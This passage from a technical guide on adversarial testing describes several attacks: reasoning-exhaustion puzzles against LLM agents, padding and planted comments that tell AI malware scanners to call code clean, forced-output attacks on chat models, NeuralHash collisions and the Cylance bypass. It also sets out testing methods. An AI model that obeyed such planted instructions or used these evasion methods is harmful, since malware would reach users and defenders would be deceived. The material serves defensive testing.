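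Coding agents, which read files written by strangers, gave more varied results. A planted puzzle made the agents reason up to 12.7 times as much in OpenCode running the Kimi K2.6 model, 4.3 times in Codex and 2.8 times in Claude Code. The finished programs passed all their tests each time, so checking the output would not have revealed the attack.

Kumar and colleagues tried three commercial and open-source guardrails, and none flagged the puzzles, presumably because a mathematics problem breaks no rule. Having another model rewrite the document first limited the increase to a factor of 1.5 or less, but accuracy fell from 60% to between 40% and 50%. Newer models may be no more resistant. Claude Fable 5 used 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, 2.3 times as many as Claude 3.7, although some of the difference may be because it reasons at greater length even when not attacked.

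Later researchers have looked for other ways to prolong reasoning:

- *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) made reasoning 3 to 9 times as long with only 10 added tokens. The search needed white-box access, but the tokens also worked on commercial models.
- *ReasoningBomb* (2026) reports averages of about 17,000 to 19,000 generated tokens across ten models, compared with 1,158 and 4,268 on two sets of harmless questions.
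- *Inducing Overthink* (2026) applies a genetic algorithm to reasoning models that the attacker can only query.
- *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes an attacker who publishes an open model with a hidden trigger. A company that deploys the model can then find it stuck in reasoning that never ends.

Results from one set-up don't reliably predict results in another. When Kumar and colleagues tried ReasoningBomb on o1 with their own questions, it increased reasoning by a factor of only 1.12. They were testing a rival to their own method, but the gap is large enough that operators should measure their own system before relying on any published factor.

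### A package that fills the context window

Malware authors have also tried to exhaust scanners with large amounts of text. ESET's article on GuardBreaker mentions an npm package whose main file repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times before a malicious script. The aim was apparently to fill the scanning model's context window, the most text it can take in at once, before it reached the script. If the phrase takes five tokens, 40,000 copies fill a 200,000-token window.

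The effect depends on the program that sends the file to the model. The program may cut the file at the limit and submit only the repeated phrase, which the model correctly classifies as harmless. It may instead submit the whole file and receive an error, or split the file into pieces and pay to scan them all. ESET does not report that the trick defeated any scanner, and a program could easily collapse the repetitions before calling the model. Varied filler would be harder to remove. A long file may also lower a model's accuracy without exceeding any limit.

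### How much crafted traffic it takes

Suppose that an ordinary request costs 1 unit of computing and a crafted one costs 40. If a share p of all requests is crafted, the average cost is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × 40 = 1 + 39p.

At p = 1%, the average is 1.39, so 1% of the traffic raises the total load by 39%. The load doubles when p is about 2.6%.

At the invented package registry, 1% is 100 uploads a day. The scanner's daily work rises from 10,000 units to 13,900. If the registry has capacity for 12,500, the scanner falls behind by the equivalent of 1,400 ordinary packages each day, and every publisher waits longer. A limit on uploads per account may not prevent this, because 100 uploads spread over 50 accounts are only two each. Shumailov and colleagues likewise point out that limiting request rates doesn't limit the computation each request uses.

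### Limits and the answers they cut off

As a defence, Shumailov and colleagues propose measuring, before deployment, how much computation ordinary inputs require, setting a threshold above that level, and stopping any input that exceeds it. The sponge example then produces an error message. If the registry stops every scan at 5 units, 100 crafted uploads use at most 500 units instead of 4,000, and the total load rises by about 4%.

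But the registry now has 100 packages without a verdict. Some harmless packages are also large or complicated, and if 0.5% of harmless packages exceed the limit, about 50 more join the queue. Reviewing all 150 by hand at 10 minutes each takes 25 hours, more than the 20 hours that reviewers already spend on an average day, so the attack now uses up reviewers' time instead of computing time. If the registry publishes the unscanned packages instead, a malware author only has to make a package slow to scan, and the result is the same as with a forced refusal. A faster automatic check, such as a search for known malicious code, can clear some of the queue, but its miss rate then applies to every package the attacker pushes past the limit.

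Each kind of limit fails in its own way:

- **Time.** A slow answer may be due to a busy machine. Shumailov and colleagues saw time and energy vary by up to a factor of 10 between similar servers. If the clock starts when a package joins the queue, a backlog can make ordinary packages time out too, so it should start when the scan does.
- **Generated tokens.** Counting tokens is more consistent than measuring time. However, a model can use up its allowance on reasoning and return an empty or unfinished answer, for which the operator still pays, as Kumar and colleagues warn.
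- **Input size.** The program must record that it cut a file short, and treat a "pass" on part of a file as no answer.
- **Spending.** A daily budget protects the registry's finances but stops the scanner for everyone once it runs out. With a budget of 12,000 units and the 13,900 units of work above, spread evenly over the day, the scanner would be off for the last 3.3 hours. An attacker could exhaust the budget first and upload the malware afterwards.

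Separate budgets for each account, with a reserve for established publishers, lessen the last problem. Some systems also allow more reasoning for inputs that seem harder. Kumar and colleagues suggest basing the amount on the trusted part of the request, because an attacker can write a document that looks difficult.

Waiting for a second check is acceptable at a registry but may not be acceptable in a moving vehicle. For systems that can't wait, Shumailov and colleagues recommend designing for the worst case and providing a safe fallback, such as slowing to a stop. Attackers can exploit this fallback too, as the protesters with traffic cones showed.

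To test the limits, the operator should first record the time and tokens that several thousand ordinary items use, including the 1% that use the most. Testers should then try random characters, long repetitive files and planted puzzles, followed by a genetic search on a private copy of the system that scores inputs by the time and tokens they use. Next, they should mix the highest-scoring inputs into ordinary traffic at 0.1%, 1% and 3% and measure how long the ordinary items wait, since the attack is meant to hurt the users who submit them. They should also deliberately trigger every limit, including the daily budget, and check the fallback each time as they would after a refusal.

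## Testing whether an attacker can choose the output

An attacker who only wants to stop a system from working can succeed by causing a refusal, a false alarm or a delay. Other attackers need a particular output, such as a malicious file being classified as safe or an innocent person's photograph being matched to an illegal one. A test that counts all errors together does not measure how often these other attackers would succeed.

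### Any wrong answer and a chosen one

Let f be the model, y the right answer for an item, and A the set of inputs that the attacker could submit and that would still serve the attacker's purpose. An attacker who is content with any error looks for an input x′ in A such that

f(x′) ≠ y.

An attacker who wants a controlled output first picks an answer t other than y, and then looks for an x′ in A such that

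f(x′) = t.

Any input that produces a chosen wrong label also causes an error, so an attacker who wants a particular label never has more inputs to choose from than one who wants any error, and usually has far fewer. An image classifier with 1,000 labels gives each label a score and answers with the highest. The attacker can cause an error by getting any of the 999 wrong labels to outscore the right one, but to get a chosen label t, the attacker needs t to outscore all 999 others. If errors were spread evenly over the wrong labels, one in 999 would produce t, but real errors cluster among similar things, so it is easier to turn a husky into a wolf than into a teapot. Testers should therefore try several targets, including some difficult ones.

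Often any output in a set T is enough for the attacker, so the condition becomes f(x′) ∈ T. A larger T makes the attack easier.

A language model can produce an enormous number of different answers, but attackers can still aim for one of them. Geiping, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, express the attacker's problem as follows:

minimise, over all x in X, the average of L(c₁ + x + c₂ + t).

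X is the set of strings the attacker may use, c₁ and c₂ are the texts before and after the attacker's string, and t is the answer the attacker wants. The plus signs again join pieces of text. L is small when the model is likely to produce t. Averaging over many versions of c₁ and c₂ helps the attacker find a string that works even when they don't know the surrounding text.

In one demonstration, the chat model Llama-2-7B had a 0% probability of producing a particular 19-digit number, even when a user asked for it directly. The researchers found a string of apparent nonsense that raised the probability to 100%. In another, 256 tokens of meaningless Chinese text made the model reply with a web address the attacker had chosen. The researchers had white-box access to a small model from 2023, so the experiments do not show how often an attacker who can only send queries would succeed against a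 current model.

Geiping and colleagues also cite a theoretical result by Wolf and colleagues. Under some assumptions, if a language model has any chance of behaving in a certain way, some sufficiently long prompt will make it do so. The proof does not help an attacker find that prompt, which may be too long to use.

### Listing the outputs that are worth paying for

The first step is to list the outputs an attacker would want, since this list determines what counts as a success. The examples below for chatbots and assistants come from Geiping and colleagues.

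| System | Output that someone would pay for | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Image matcher | A match between a harmless picture and an illegal one | Someone who wants to frame the picture's owner |
| Malware scanner | "Pass" for a malicious package | The malware's author |
| Malware scanner | "Flag" for a harmless package | A rival of its publisher |
| Customer-service chatbot | A promise of a full refund | A dishonest customer |
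| Chatbot that recommends websites | A link to a chosen page | A fraudster |
| Email assistant | A message that forwards the user's private mail | A thief |

Forcing a chosen output can be worth an attacker's effort even if the attack rarely works. An attack that makes a chatbot talk nonsense in 90% of attempts will cause some complaints. If an attack makes it promise a refund in 1% of attempts, a customer can keep trying until it does, and the company may then have to pay or dispute the promise.

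Testers should write down the target outputs before they begin. If they search the model's wrong answers afterwards for interesting ones, they will count coincidences as successes.

The two formulas are equivalent for a detector with only two possible outputs. A scanner built on a language model can also refuse to answer or return something the rest of the system can't read. The test should record these outcomes separately from a verdict that the file is safe, since they help a malware author only if the system fails open.

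### Apple's system for matching pictures

A perceptual hash is a short string of bits computed from a picture and designed to stay the same when someone resizes, compresses or slightly edits the picture. A service can keep a list of hashes of known illegal pictures and check each new picture's hash against it. A collision occurs when two different pictures have the same hash, and an attacker who deliberately creates one has forged a match.

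In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to look for known pictures of child sexual abuse among the photographs that people upload to iCloud, its online storage service. It would have worked like this:

1. A neural network on the phone, called NeuralHash, converts each picture into 128 numbers.
2. The phone computes 96 different weighted sums of those numbers and writes down a 1 for each positive sum and a 0 for each of the others. The result is a 96-bit hash.
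3. The phone compares the hash with an encrypted copy of the list, without learning whether it matches, and uploads an encrypted record along with the picture.
4. When an account reaches a threshold of about 30 matches, Apple's server can decrypt small copies of the matching pictures.
5. The server checks these copies with a second perceptual hash, which works differently from the first.
6. An employee looks at any that still match. If they are illegal, Apple closes the account and reports it.

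Apple said the chance of incorrectly flagging any given account would be less than one in a trillion per year. Most of that protection comes from the threshold of 30 matches. Suppose an account holds a million harmless photographs, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of matching by accident. On average, one will match. The chance that 30 or more will match is less than one in 10³².

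This calculation assumes independent accidents. Someone who prepares 30 pictures that all match violates that assumption, as does a spammer who resends the one message that got through. Even without an attacker, a long series of nearly identical photographs could violate it.

### Which layers the attacks reached

The matching took place on the phone, so the network had to be stored there. Within two weeks of the announcement, a developer had extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's operating system. Others then used it to construct a grey pattern with the same hash as a photograph of a dog. Apple replied that the extracted version was not final and that its server would run a second check.

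There are about 8 × 10²⁸ possible 96-bit hashes. If a list contained a million of them, an attacker who guessed at random would need about 8 × 10²² attempts to match one. An attacker who has the network can instead use its parameters to work out how each pixel affects each of the 96 sums, then adjust the pixels until every sum has the sign that the target hash requires. Evasion is much easier. NeuralHash counted only identical hashes as a match, so changing the sign of a single sum is enough to hide a picture.

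Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, tested both attacks on real photographs, using a list of harmless pictures in place of the secret list. They forged matches for about 90% of the images. They also prevented matches, both with small computed changes and with edits that anyone can make in a photo program. They concluded that this kind of hashing was not ready for client-side scanning, which checks files on the user's own device.

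The two attacks affect Apple's layers differently:

| Layer | Forged match | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash on the phone | Worked on about 90% of images | Worked |
| Threshold of about 30 | The attacker has to get about 30 altered pictures into the victim's account | The attacker has to keep the number of matches below 30 |
| Second hash on the server | Outsiders could not test it, because Apple did not publish it | The hidden picture never gets this far |
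| Human review | Untested | The hidden picture never gets this far |

All the layers have to agree before Apple reports anyone, so each additional layer makes it harder to frame someone but does nothing to stop evasion. If 90% of altered pictures matched, an attacker would need about 34 to get 30 matches. If 10% of those matches also fooled the second hash, a reviewer would see about three pictures. The reviewer would dismiss a grey pattern or a dog, but might misjudge a small copy of a legal pornographic picture of an adult. The attacker would also have to get the pictures into the victim's account, perhaps through a messaging app that saves incoming pictures automatically.

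The threshold makes evasion harder for people with large collections. To stay below 30 matches, someone with 1,000 listed pictures would have to hide at least 971 of them, while someone with 100 would have to hide only 71.

Apple postponed the system in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, so nobody knows how well the later layers would have worked. The published attacks show that the one-in-a-trillion figure is of little use for estimating the risk of deliberate forgery. Apple expected some forgery, so it planned a second hash.

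### Image hashes after NeuralHash

Other systems accept a match when two hashes are close but not identical. Researchers at Imperial College London extended an evasion attack to the network that won Facebook's 2021 Image Similarity Challenge. They converted its output into a 256-bit hash, much as NeuralHash does, and measured the share of bits that differed between two hashes. Tolerating more differing bits makes evasion harder, because the attacker has to change more of them, but it also makes a match easier to forge, because fewer bits have to agree. Operators should therefore test both attacks at the same tolerance, since a vendor could improve one result by making the other worse.

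A defence may address only evasion or only forged matches. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) proposes a way to strengthen existing hashes against evasion without retraining the network, but this would not necessarily protect them against forged matches.

*Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) makes a stronger claim about a system that recognises AI-generated pictures by their hashes. It argues that training the network on attacked images makes both attacks extremely difficult, even for an attacker who knows the network's parameters. It also claims that forged matches are impossible because the system encrypts the stored hashes. However, AI-generated pictures are often public, and an attacker who has the network and a copy of a listed picture can compute its hash without seeing the list. Apple had encrypted its list too, and the researchers who created collisions in 2021 did not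 need to read it.

An attacker can also forge a match without touching the victim's pictures. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker alters an illegal picture so that its hash equals that of a harmless picture the victim already has. Once somebody adds the altered picture to the list, the victim's picture matches it. The description of an image matcher should therefore record who can add to the list and how they check new entries.

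*Media Integrity and Authentication* recommends human verification wherever a match has serious consequences. It also warns that operators may be unable to move an existing list to a new hashing method. If they have kept only the hashes and not the pictures, they cannot compute new hashes, so they may have to keep using a method that attackers know how to fool.

### Persuading a scanner that malware is harmless

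Some malware authors try to get a file passed as safe by writing that verdict into the file itself. According to Check Point's *AI Evasion*, the experimental sample that the company found in 2025 was an attempt to make AI models call the file harmless. ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity found similar text in the malicious Python packages of June 2026, with instructions to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean. This is riskier for the attacker than text that provokes a refusal, because a model that recognises the trick can treat it as evidence against the file.

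Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) measured how well this kind of text works. Cloudflare hosts and protects websites, and its Workers service runs small programs for customers. In March 2026, its researchers found a Workers script with thousands of lines of comments telling AI reviewers, in several languages, that the code was legitimate and performed only routine tasks.

The researchers first tested such comments at the top of short pieces of code, with about 2,700 requests to language models. For most of the cheaper models, the comments backfired and made detection more likely. Short pieces of code are unlike the complete scripts that a real scanner receives, so the researchers ran a larger experiment:

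- They took 100 scripts that Cloudflare had already blocked as malicious or abusive. Of these, 52 were for phishing, 35 ran proxies (programs that relay traffic, often to hide where it comes from), 7 hosted files and 6 abused streaming services.
- They made 23 versions of each script by inserting between 1 and 1,000 comments at random places between statements. The comments were in English, Estonian, Arabic, Chinese or Russian.
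- They asked seven models for a verdict on each script. Four were cheap, fast models and three were leading ("frontier") ones. Cloudflare does not name them.

Cloudflare reports 18,400 requests in total, although 100 scripts, 23 versions and seven models would need only 16,100. These are the main results:

| Comparison | Share detected, original scripts | Share detected, with added comments |
|---|---|---|
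| Most vulnerable model, 20 comments | 90% | 67% |
| One frontier model, 1,000 comments | 67% | 76% |
| Average, comments under 1% of the file | 67.3% | 53.3% |
| Average, comments over 25% of the file | 67.3% | 99% |

The first row is the clearest evidence that the comments can work. A drop of 23 scripts out of 100 is too large to attribute to chance, although this was the worst of the seven models. If detection at the invented package registry fell by the same 23 percentage points, the scanner would miss 5.6 malicious packages a day instead of 1.

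Detection rates rose again for most of the models when scripts contained very large numbers of comments. A model's output depends on the whole file, including the comments. One comment saying that the code is safe could pass for clumsy documentation, but honest programmers rarely tell AI reviewers this hundreds of times, so the repetition is itself evidence of deception. One of the cheaper models flagged 91% of the scripts with 1,000 comments. Another cheap model, however, detected fewer scripts with comments than without, and the number of comments made almost no difference.

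The language of the comments also affected how many scripts were flagged. One model flagged 14 percentage points more scripts when the comments were in Russian, while some models flagged fewer when they were in Estonian. A scanner biased against Russian comments might wrongly flag harmless code by Russian-speaking programmers, but the experiment included no harmless scripts to test this.

### Comments or file size

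File size mattered much more than comments. The models detected nearly all the scripts under 500 KB but only 12–18% of those over 3 MB, whether or not the researchers had added comments. Legitimate programs often include large third-party libraries, so a large file is not suspicious in itself. Padding can also fool detectors that are not language models, as researchers showed in 2019 with the antivirus product Cylance.

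The largest context window in the test held 2.8 MB and the smallest 376 KB, so no model could read all of a script over 3 MB. Cloudflare had to shorten 47 of the scripts to make them fit. Some of the misses may therefore have occurred because the malicious part had been cut. Cloudflare reports that models also missed malicious code that fit in the window but was surrounded by thousands of lines of harmless code. An operator should find out which problem the scanner has, because scanning a file in pieces avoids the cuts but may not help the model find malicious code among harmless code.

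File size also makes the percentages for sparse and dense comments hard to interpret. If each comment is 200 characters long, twenty comments make up less than 1% of a file only when the original has more than about 400,000 characters. A thousand comments exceed 25% only when the original has fewer than 600,000. The sparse group therefore contains more large scripts, which the models often missed anyway, and the dense group contains mostly small ones, which they nearly always caught. The fall to 53% and the rise to 99% may be largely due to file size. To isolate the effect of the comments, the researchers would have to compare each script with its original.

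Adding 20 comments raised detection by 4.9 percentage points in at least one group of similarly sized scripts, which is a further reason not to assume that sparse comments generally help attackers.

The percentages also leave out some failures. With 1,000 or more comments, two of the frontier models sometimes returned garbled text or refused to answer, and Cloudflare excluded these malformed answers from at least part of its analysis. Excluding them is reasonable when measuring how well the comments persuade a model, but in a system that fails open, each one lets a malicious script through. If a scanner gave no usable answer for 20 of 100 malicious scripts and flagged 76 of the other 80, its detection rate would be 95% excluding the unusable answers and 76% counting them as misses.

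Because the test included no harmless scripts, a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The 35 proxy scripts may have added to the confusion, since a proxy can have legitimate uses and a model might reasonably classify one differently from Cloudflare's rules. Cloudflare recommends asking the model specific questions, such as whether a script is a proxy or a phishing page, instead of asking whether it is abusive.

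### Can defenders always detect the text?

*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, October 2026) describes 84 samples of real malware containing text aimed at AI scanners. The samples, gathered between January 2025 and July 2026, come from four malware families. Fetterman works for Talos, Cisco's security research group.

The oldest family, FRUITSHELL, gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It opens with a two-line comment, addressed to AI models, with the false claim that the file needs no analysis because it only generates prime numbers. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four authors or groups. Attackers also copy from professional security testers. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026), Talos traced one such text to an instructor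 who teaches simulated attacks. The text appeared in unrelated malware within a year of its first confirmed use in a real attack.

Fetterman reports that the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. This is a share of runs, not files, so an attack might succeed about a third of the time on any file, or nearly always on a few files. Outcomes "in the attacker's favour" may also include results other than a clean verdict, so 35% is not necessarily the rate at which a scanner would pass malware.

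If each attempt did have an independent 35% chance of producing a pass, an attacker who could submit three different versions of a file would get at least one through 73% of the time, and one who could submit ten would succeed almost 99% of the time. If the registry instead scanned every file three times and published it only after three passes, the attacker's chance would fall to about 4% per file. In practice, repeated scanning would probably lower the attacker's chance by less than this, because a text that fools a model once is likely to fool it again.

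Fetterman argues that text of this kind must always be in plain language, so defenders can always detect it. He is right that the text must be readable by the time it reaches the model, because a model cannot act on words it cannot read. But the comments in Cloudflare's experiment were all readable, and they still changed some verdicts. The model that gives the verdict may not recognise the trick, so the operator needs a separate check for the text itself. A program that examines every line can find one comment in a 3 MB file as easily as in a short one. If Cloudflare's result for sparse comments is not just an effect of file size, such a program can catch the cases that the models handle worst.

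Finding the text is still harder than Fetterman's argument suggests. A search for known phrases would have found all nine copies of the FRUITSHELL comment, but a malware author can reword it in seconds. A broader search for any text addressed to an AI would also find harmless packages, because many programmers now leave instructions for coding assistants in their projects. Suppose such text appears in 2% of the registry's harmless uploads and half of its malicious ones. The search would then flag about 200 harmless packages and 10 malicious ones a day, and reviewing them all would take 35 hours.

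Cloudflare suggests removing all comments before the model reads the code. This usually does little harm, but a program can read its own file and decode something hidden in a comment, so other checks should still examine the original. Attackers can also put reassuring words in variable names, so Cloudflare recommends replacing those with neutral ones.

The registry could scan each package with and without its comments and hold it if either scan flags it. If only the scan without comments flags a package, the comments may have been there to mislead the scanner. Scanning twice would double the computation and could raise the daily false alarms from 100 to as many as 200. It also wouldn't help against padding, which lowered detection the most in Cloudflare's experiment and leaves no suspicious text to find.

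### Running the test

For a malware scanner, testers need a set of malicious packages and a set of harmless ones. They should make these versions of each package:

- the original
- one with neutral comments
- one with comments of the same length claiming that the code is safe
- one with a large harmless library added
- one with both the library and the claims

The neutral comments show whether the claims themselves have an effect or whether any added text would do the same. The testers should scan every version several times and record each pass, flag, refusal and unreadable answer.

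The attack success rate for a chosen output is

(packages that change from "flag" to "pass") / (packages that the scanner originally flagged).

The change in the overall detection rate can understate the attacker's success rate. Cloudflare's most vulnerable model went from 90 detections to 67, so at least 23 of the 90 scripts (26%) changed from "flag" to "pass". The true number could be higher, because the comments may also have led the model to flag some scripts it had missed at first. If 30 scripts changed from "flag" to "pass" and 7 changed the other way, the total would still be 67, but the success rate would be 33%. An attacker who can find out which version passes will use that one, so testers should also report the share of packages for which at least one version passed.

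The harmless packages show whether a saboteur could use the same comments to block someone else's work. Cloudflare found that a thousand reassuring comments made most models more suspicious of malicious scripts. They may have the same effect on harmless scripts, in which case a saboteur could cause a false alarm by getting such comments into a rival's project.

For an image matcher, testers should use a stand-in list of harmless pictures and measure evasion and forged matches separately at every layer. They should compute the forgeries against the first hash and try them on the second, because a second hash adds little protection if the same pictures fool both. They should also repeat the test with forgeries computed against both hashes at once, in case an attacker obtains the second. Reviewers should see some forged matches among their ordinary work, at the same reduced size and without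 warning, since a reviewer who knows about the test will look more carefully.

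## Testing with attacks that look like ordinary data

Most of the large scripts in Cloudflare's experiment escaped detection, even those with no added text aimed at the models. Testing only slight changes to existing items will miss unstructured attacks like these, which look like ordinary data.

### No original to compare with

Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, give a formal definition for images. Let f(x) be the classifier's label for an image x, and o(x) the label that people would give it. An unrestricted adversarial example is any image that people can recognise and for which

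f(x) ≠ o(x).

The small-change definition also requires the image to lie within a distance ε of an image the classifier gets right. Every small-change attack therefore also meets the wider definition. So does every ordinary mistake, such as classifying a dachshund in a hot dog costume as a hot dog.

A photograph of a bird still shows a bird after a change of 0.01 per pixel, so testers can have a program make thousands of altered copies and give each one the original's label. If the program makes new pictures instead, there is no original label to copy, and people have to look at each picture to say what it shows.

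The distance limit also lets researchers prove, for some classifiers, that no change of up to 0.1 per pixel will alter the answer for a particular image. They have no comparable proof for all pictures of bicycles, because nobody has a formula for what counts as one.

Defences that look for signs of tampering may have nothing to find, as with TabooRAG's readable fake documents.

### The bird-or-bicycle contest

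Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest to test classifiers without any limit on the size of a change. The task was to tell birds from bicycles, which people find easy and which models can do perfectly on ordinary test images. The proposed rules were:

- Defenders publish a model, including its code and parameters. For each image, it must answer "bird" or "bicycle" or abstain.
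- Attackers may submit any image, up to 10 a day per team.
- Several people label each submitted image. It counts only if they all agree that it is obviously a bird or obviously a bicycle.
- If the model gives such an image the wrong label, the defence is broken. Abstaining is not a mistake.
- To stop models from abstaining on everything, each one must correctly label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images.
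- The first defence to survive for 90 days wins half of the prize money.

A defence counts as broken after a single mistake, however many other attacks it has resisted. This standard is strict but realistic, because a real attacker can often reuse one input that works. Surviving for 90 days would not prove that a model makes no such mistakes.

Other rules help the defender. To make the challenge as easy as possible for defenders, the organisers excluded ambiguous pictures, such as a bird riding a bicycle (Brown and Olsson, 2018, *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*). A malware scanner can't exclude ambiguous cases. For example, a remote-control program may be a support tool or a spying tool, depending on who installs it.

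The contest also lets models abstain more often than most operators could tolerate, so a winning model might be unusable as a scanner. At the invented package registry, a model that abstained on 20% of ordinary uploads would send reviewers 2,000 packages a day, or 333 hours of work.

The organisers planned a warm-up with three fixed attacks. Two search for changes to individual pixels, and the third shifts and rotates the image. The full contest, with prizes for both sides, would start only once researchers could reliably defeat these attacks. The organisers expected many of the warm-up defences to work against these three attacks but fail against others. Both documents describe the contest plan, so they are useful for designing a test but contain no evidence about how well any defence performed.

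### Generated images against certified defences

Song and colleagues attacked two classifiers of handwritten digits with certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee against small changes. They first trained a generator, a neural network that turns a list of random numbers and a chosen digit into a picture of that digit. The attack then works as follows:

1. The program chooses a digit, such as 3, and a random list of numbers.
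2. It adjusts the numbers to find a picture that the classifier under attack gets wrong, by minimising

   loss = A + λ₁ × B + λ₂ × C.

3. Five people look at the resulting picture and choose a digit or say that it shows none. The majority decides whether it is still a 3.

A is small when the classifier gives a wrong answer with high confidence. B penalises moving far from the starting list, so that different starting lists produce different pictures. C is small when a second classifier still labels the picture as a 3. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of B and C.

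The researchers made 1,000 pictures of each digit for each defence:

| Defence | Highest possible success rate for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel | Success rate of generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 35.0% | 86.6% |
| Kolter and Wong | 5.8% | 88.8% |

The guarantees still hold, as Song and colleagues point out, because they never covered pictures made from scratch. The two columns also measure different things. All the generated pictures fooled the classifier by design, so 88.8% is the share in which people still saw the intended digit. That share depends heavily on the quality of the generator. For the digit 1, the shares were only 48.3% and 57.3%. The figures show that many pictures fool these classifiers, but they don't measure how often an attacker's search would succeed.

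The pictures also looked somewhat unnatural. When people saw a generated picture next to a real one, they identified the generated one 77–78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Small-change attacks were easier to spot, at 88–93%, when ε was raised until they succeeded about as often as the generated pictures. These results are from 2018, and better generators have probably made such pictures harder to spot since then. Whether people can spot them matters only where a person looks at the input.

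Training on attacked images did not stop the generated pictures either. They succeeded 85.2% of the time against one well-known digit classifier trained this way, even though each had to make the classifier output a particular wrong digit. The best published small-change attack on the same classifier had succeeded on 10.4% of images.

Five other digit classifiers did much better on the same pictures, correctly labelling between 77% and 95% of them. Adding a small computed change to each picture lowered their accuracy to between 63% and 85%. A second, differently trained model may therefore catch many of these attacks, at least until the attacker searches for pictures that fool both models.

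### Game text in malicious files

For malware, an attacker may not need a generator, because ordinary programs contain plenty of harmless-looking material. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how two researchers used text from a video game to get malware past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that relied on machine learning. One of them told SearchSecurity that the analysis, the attack and the article took about a week altogether (*Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*).

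The product turned each file into 7,000 numbers describing its properties. A neural network combined them into a score from −1,000 for the most malicious files to +1,000 for the most harmless. Many of the numbers depended on which strings (pieces of text) the file contained. A separate mechanism could override the score for files that closely resembled one of a few dozen known program families.

One family on that list was a popular online game. The researchers guessed that the product had once flagged the game by mistake, and that Cylance had then retrained the model to classify it as harmless. If so, the model might treat the game's strings as strong evidence that a file is safe. They bought the game, extracted about 5 MB of strings from its main program and added them to the end of a version of Mimikatz, a tool that steals passwords. The file's score rose from −852 to +999.

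The added text did not affect how the malware ran. By comparing the game's strings with those that the model used, the researchers cut the addition to 60 KB. They tried this shorter version on two sets of malware:

- **The ten most common malware families of May 2019**, according to the Center for Internet Security. The article's summary claims success on all ten, while its main text says "almost all".
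- **384 malicious files from online collections.** With several copies of the text added, the product classified 88.54% as harmless, or 340 files. Their average score was 750.

### Why the model could be steered

The model treated harmless text as evidence that a file was safe, even if the program never used that text. Suppose a detector adds up its evidence, with a file's malicious features contributing −8 and each familiar harmless string contributing +0.01. Adding 2,000 such strings raises the total from −8 to +12, although all the malicious features remain. Cylance's network was more complicated than a sum, but the researchers also got better scores by adding the same text several times.

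Adding signs of harmlessness to a malicious program takes almost no work, which can make it much easier than removing the signs of malice. A detector would resist this attack if added material could only make a file look more suspicious. But such a detector couldn't use harmless features to clear legitimate programs, so it would probably raise more false alarms. If Skylight's guess about the game is right, Cylance created the weakness while trying to correct a false alarm.

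BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, disputed the researchers' description of the method as a "universal bypass". It said that the method got past only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. It announced three changes:

- The software that reads files would detect manipulated features and keep them from affecting the score.
- The model would detect when certain features had too much influence.
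- The model would no longer use the features that were easiest to manipulate.

Skylight Cyber's researchers ran modified malware on computers protected by Cylance, and nothing else in the product blocked it. This counts against the claim that other components would have stopped the attack, although the article does not list the files they ran. In September 2019, the researchers wrote that the method still worked on the home edition. Cylance had told them the business edition was fixed, but they could not check this.

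The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives two success rates, about 85% as reported by Skylight and 50% in Cylance's own tests. The center, which publishes warnings about security flaws, concluded that an attacker would need little effort at either rate. The difference would also matter little to the registry, which would miss about 18 malicious packages a day at Skylight's rate and about 10 at Cylance's, instead of 1. The center expected the fix to stop attacks that use the published strings, but thought that attackers could almost certainly manipulate other features.

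Skylight did not warn Cylance before it published. *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (Loeb, 2019) criticised this as a departure from normal practice. One of the researchers told SearchSecurity that they did not consider the method a software vulnerability. Operators can't count on a warning, so the repair time in the system description matters more.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

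Cylance's model had an obvious flaw, so a more capable system might resist such attacks. The board game Go is a good test because programs have long played it better than any human. Players take turns placing stones on a grid, and capture a group of enemy stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. An attacker can only make legal moves, so there is no original input to alter.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo uses a neural network to evaluate positions and searches ahead before each move, with the amount of search measured in "visits". The attacking program learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position to help predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's parameters.

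The first attack tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a rule to prevent this, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games. But when they trained a new attacker against the corrected program, it found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, surrounded the ring and captured it. These are the results of this "cyclic" attack against the original KataGo:

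| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, so more search is not a practical defence. In the games it lost, KataGo's estimated chance of winning gave no useful warning, because it typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

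The attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs can beat it, and it beats KataGo only because of this blind spot. Training the attacker took about 2,200 days of computing on a single graphics processor, 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

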